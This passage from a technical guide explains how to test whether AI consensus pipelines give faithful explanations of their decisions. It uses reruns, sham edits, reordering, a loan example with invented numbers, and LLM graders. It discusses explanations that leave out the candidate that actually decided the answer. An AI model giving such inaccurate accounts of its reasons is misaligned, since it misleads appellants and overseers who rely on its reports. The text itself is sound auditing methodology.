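| I checked A's income figure against the payslip | Put a wrong figure in A's output | The model accepts the wrong figure |
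| C overlooked the applicant's debts | Rerun C with the debts removed from its input | C's advice changes |

The first check needs only the saved record, and software can do it when the outputs are short labels. It should be scored separately as report accuracy, since a misquotation doesn't make the stated reason false. The other checks need new runs, usually more than one each.

Those runs require a saved record of the exact prompt, the model versions and settings, the order of the candidates and their labels. *Transparency in Agentic AI* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, finds that researchers have paid too little attention to what agents should record and how to verify it. It proposes a standard audit record called the Minimal Explanation Packet. Chaduvula and colleagues describe a version containing the explanation, the evidence behind it and signs of its reliability,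 such as the results of replays. A consensus pipeline could also store the results of the tests below in this packet.

### Rerunning without any change

Next, the tester sends the deciding model the same input many times and counts how often the answer changes. Without this measure of replay noise, the tester can't tell whether an edit caused a change in the answer.

*Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026), a study of agents in a social-deduction game, uses a hosted model that can answer the same prompt differently even with random word choice switched off. The study therefore compares every edited replay with unchanged ones.

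*Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* (Matteson, 2026) traced such noise to rounding. The order in which a server adds numbers depends on which other requests it is processing, and the tiny differences that result can tip a close choice between two words. Matteson took small models' solutions to school mathematics problems, found words where the model had nearly chosen another, swapped in the alternative and measured the effect on the final answer. Two identical batches of requests with the same random seeds differed on whether the effect was positive, negative or zero in 9% to 23% of the cases counted. Software that fixes the order of the arithmetic eliminated the disagreement. The study deliberately selected close choices, so most decisions should be more stable.

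Matteson also found that the noise roughly averages out over many measurements but makes identifying the most important words unreliable. The same would apply to candidates. A tester who measures ten candidates and reports the one with the largest effect will tend to overestimate that effect, and should measure that candidate again with fresh runs.

Ignoring replay noise can make a useless component look valuable. *CausalOdyssey* (Chen, 2026) describes a pipeline of four agents that ranks possible diagnoses for patients with rare diseases. Only one of the agents can change the ranking. When Chen removed the others and reran the system on 1,122 cases, the share of patients whose correct diagnosis ranked first still changed by up to 2.4 percentage points. A developer who didn't know the design could easily have attributed the difference to the removed agents.

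The reruns also have to call the model again, because stored responses can't reveal any noise. *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault* (2026) distinguishes fresh runs from replays, in which software returns stored responses without calling the model. In that study, results varied by four test items between runs, so it draws no conclusion from a change of two.

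*Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026), which replays the work of programming agents, points out that averaging over more reruns can't generally remove a systematic difference between the original and the replay. For example, if the provider has updated the deciding model since the decision, 20 reruns may all differ from the original in the same way. The tester should therefore alternate edited and unedited runs on the same day. If the decision changes in many of the unedited runs, the original decision may no longer be reproducible.

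### Replacing, reordering and relabelling

The tester then replaces one candidate at a time, preferably with an answer that a member model gave on another run. The tester also replaces groups of candidates, because single replacements can miss the influence of members that agree with each other (the problem that Shapley values address). Finally, the tester runs the deciding model with no candidates, to see what it does with the task alone, and with every candidate replaced, to see what it does when all the members disagree with it.

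Any edit might disturb the model, whatever its content. *Counterfactual Sensitivity Is Not Repairability* (2026) deals with this in a test of an agent that answers questions about videos. It compares an edit that destroys the evidence with a sham edit, using the same number of replays for both:

effect = P(answer changes after the real edit) − P(answer changes after the sham edit)

Replay noise affects both terms equally, so on average it cancels. A suitable sham edit for a candidate output is a paraphrase that keeps the answer and the reasons. If paraphrasing B changes the decision nearly as often as reversing B's advice, the decision depends more on B's wording than on its advice.

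To test the effect of order, the tester can rotate the list so that each candidate appears in each position once. This takes only as many orders as there are candidates, so ten candidates need 10 of the more than 3.6 million possible orders. To test the effect of labels, the tester swaps the model names or letters and leaves the texts where they are.

The last step is to compare what affected the decision with the reason the explanation gave. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes a faithfulness measure as a set of choices about which comparisons to make, what response counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results into one number. Measures that differ in these choices can rank the same explanations differently. A tester should make these choices, including the rule for what counts as naming a candidate, before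 seeing any results.

### An example with invented numbers

As an example with invented numbers, suppose that models A and B advise refusing a loan, C advises granting it, and the deciding model refuses. In 20 unchanged reruns, the deciding model grants the loan in 2. The tester then replaces B's output with advice to grant the loan, keeping its position and label, and the deciding model grants the loan in 14 of 20 runs. Of the 20 explanations from the unchanged reruns, 3 name B as a reason.

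The effect of the replacement is

14/20 − 2/20 = 0.70 − 0.10 = 0.60

and its standard error is

√(0.70 × 0.30 / 20 + 0.10 × 0.90 / 20) = √0.015 ≈ 0.12

The usual 95% interval for the gap, 1.96 standard errors either way, is 0.36 to 0.84. This is a rough approximation with only 20 runs in each group. Newcombe's method, which suits small samples better, gives 0.30 to 0.77. If the replacement had no effect, a gap this large would occur by chance in about one in 4,000 experiments. The tester can therefore be confident that replacing B affects the decision, but not about how large the effect is.

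The explanations name B in 15% of runs, with a 95% interval of 5% to 36%. Subtracting this from the 60 points would not give a measure of unfaithfulness, because the 60 points measure changes in the answer, while the 15% is how often the text mentions B.

A better comparison uses the number of runs in which B's advice decided the answer. The model refuses in about 18 of 20 runs with the original B and in about 6 of 20 with the replacement, so B's advice must have decided the answer in 12 to 14 runs. Only 3 explanations name B, so at least about 9 leave it out even though it decided the answer. If the effect is at the lower end of its interval, B decided the answer in 6 runs, and the number of explanations that wrongly leave it out falls to 3.

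Even this conclusion depends on what the other 17 explanations contain. If they mention that two of the three models advised refusal, they include B without naming it, and a reader could correctly predict from them that reversing B's advice would change the decision. The low naming rate would then be no evidence against them. But if they mention only the applicant's income, many of them omit something the decision depended on.

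The result might also reflect an unusually persuasive replacement, so the tester should try a paraphrase of B and at least one other text that advises granting the loan. The 40 runs concern a single applicant, so they could support that applicant's appeal but don't show how often the pipeline's explanations are wrong. To estimate that, a developer should spread the same number of runs over many applicants, with a few for each.

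### Pipelines with a known rule

A test that finds no fault with an explanation is reassuring only if it would have detected a false one. *SIFT* (2026), which studies how to detect unfaithful reasoning, notes that nobody can directly observe whether reasoning is faithful. Researchers have to rely on expert review or construct cases, for example by adding a decisive cue that the reasoning doesn't mention.

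The simplest way to build a test case for a consensus pipeline is to replace the deciding model with software. One version returns the majority answer and another always returns the first candidate, like Majority and Copier in the earlier example. A language model then writes the same explanation for both, saying that the answer was chosen because most candidates agreed on it. The tester, who doesn't know which version is which, runs the full protocol and should reject the explanation only for Copier. If the protocol catches 20 out of 20 false explanations, its true detection rate is at least 86% with 95% confidence. Measuring the false alarm rate requires a similar number of true explanations.

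Software that always obeys its rule is easier to diagnose than a language model. A harder test would use software that follows its rule in 90% of runs and chooses at random in the rest, or that copies the first candidate only when the members disagree.

*VACS* (Zhang, Goel and Ahmad, 2026) is a published example of a known decision rule. Four agents answer a question, and a formula weights each agent's vote partly by its past accuracy, adds terms for safety and other constraints, and selects the answer with the highest total. Zhang and colleagues tested explanations of these decisions against three alternatives, including reasons chosen at random.

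| Explanation | Expert rating (1–5) | Fall in the winning margin after changing the cited steps | Sufficiency score | Deletion score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random reasons | 1.9 | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.49 |
| Steps that passed a formal check | 3.4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| Steps with the largest calculated effect | 3.2 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.41 |
| VACS | 4.5 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.41 |

Experts much preferred the VACS explanations to random reasons, but changing the steps that VACS cited reduced the winning margin only slightly more than changing random steps. The sufficiency score can't detect a false explanation here, because random reasons also get the maximum score. The formally checked steps rank first on one measure and last on another, the kind of disagreement that *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* describes. Zhang and colleagues conclude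 that the results support the faithfulness of their explanations. The deletion score gives some support for this conclusion, but the experts' ratings mainly show that the explanations are plausible.

### The cost of more members

Most of the cost comes from running the deciding model, since the tester can usually reuse the member models' stored outputs. For *n* members, a basic design has 3*n* + 2 conditions, made up of one unchanged, *n* single replacements, *n* paraphrases, *n* − 1 further orders, one with every candidate replaced and one with no candidates. With 20 runs of each, that is 220 calls for three members and 640 for ten. Calls are also longer when there are more members, so the deciding model reads about ten times as much candidate text for ten members as for three.

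Testing every combination of original and replaced candidates takes far more calls. At 20 runs per combination, a panel of three needs 160 calls and a panel of ten needs 20,480. One way to find joint influence in a large panel with fewer calls is to replace candidates one after another in a random order until the answer changes, then repeat with other orders.

Checking claims before release also uses more tokens per decision. The system that Kim and colleagues built used about 38,700 tokens per question with the tests and 14,900 without them. A developer could reserve such checks for refusals and other decisions that people are likely to appeal.

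*Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) describes a way to save replays when only the average effect matters. A model predicts the effect of every change, and the tester replays a random selection. Where there is no replay, the estimate is the prediction. Where there is one, and the chance of selecting it was *p*, the estimate is

prediction + (observed effect − prediction) / p

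Suppose the prediction is 0.2, the true effect is 1 and *p* is 0.25. The estimate is 0.2 three times out of four and 3.4 otherwise, which averages 1. The average is correct even with a poor predictor, as long as nobody adjusts the predictor after seeing the replays. Single estimates are nearly useless, though, so this method suits a developer's audit but not an individual appeal.

### When an early step changes everything after it

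Some pipelines search for documents, summarise them and consult the models several times before deciding, so a change to the search results alters every later step.

*Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* uses saved checkpoints to test how one player's way of speaking affects a game. The software reuses stored responses up to the first rewritten speech, then regenerates everything after it. Control replays, which leave the speeches unchanged, must start from the same point because each regenerated step adds noise, and a control that regenerated only the last step would underestimate that noise.

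Suppose an agent attributes a refusal to an unpaid debt that its search found. If the tester removes the debt from the search results and reruns every later step, the test shows the debt's total effect. If the tester removes it only from the documents that the deciding model reads, the stored candidate outputs still mention it, and the decision may not change. Both results can be correct, since the debt may have affected the decision only through the candidate outputs. The tester has to decide whether the explanation is about the debt's total effect or only its direct effect on the deciding model.

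Reading the log is a poor substitute for these reruns. *Where Did It All Go Wrong?* (Banerjee, Nair and Borogovac, 2025) used a panel of models to search the logs of failed multi-agent runs for the original mistake. The panel identified the responsible agent in about 68% of cases but the exact step in only 27% to 29%. Current models would probably do better than the Claude 3.5 Sonnet used there, but they would still be inferring causes from the log.

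### Closed models

A company that rents a closed model can run all these tests, because its own software assembles the prompt. A customer who sees only the finished decision has to rely on the company or an auditor with access to run them.

Renting makes the results less precise. The software that eliminated the noise in Matteson's experiment has to run on the server, so a company that doesn't control the server can only measure the noise and average over it. Many providers also hide the probabilities behind an answer, so a candidate that reduces the probability of refusal from 95% to 75% may have no visible effect in a handful of runs.

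Providers also retire models. Once the version that made a decision is gone, no one can test what caused that decision. A company that expects appeals should therefore run the tests while the model is available and keep the results with the record of the decision.

### Using a model as the grader

With hundreds of explanations to read, a developer will probably have a language model decide which of them name a candidate. Vineis and colleagues compared such a grader with a human annotator on 86 explanations. The human rated 33 of them (38%) poor overall. The grader rated about 20% poor, and identified only 11 of the human's 33. The gap was widest for explanations that a model had written directly from the log, of which the grader approved 83% and the human 22%.

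The grader did much better when it compared each explanation with the structured report, catching 14 of the 16 that the human had found unfaithful to the log. It therefore seems safer to ask a grader whether an explanation gives B's advice as a reason than whether the explanation is good. The grader also shouldn't know which candidate turned out to be influential, or it may read that candidate into vague wording.

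Kim and colleagues limited the grader's role further. It only proposed predictions, which they checked by running the game-playing network. The choice of grader still affected the results. Using a smaller model from the same family lowered the score for tested explanations from 46% to 28%, although they still scored higher than the alternatives.

A developer can estimate a grader's errors by having people label a sample of the same explanations. If the grader misses a third of the explanations that name B, then 4 or 5 explanations in the invented example probably named it, rather than the 3 the grader found. The conclusion would still hold, because B was decisive in at least 12 runs, but an error of that size could reverse the result for a candidate with a smaller effect.
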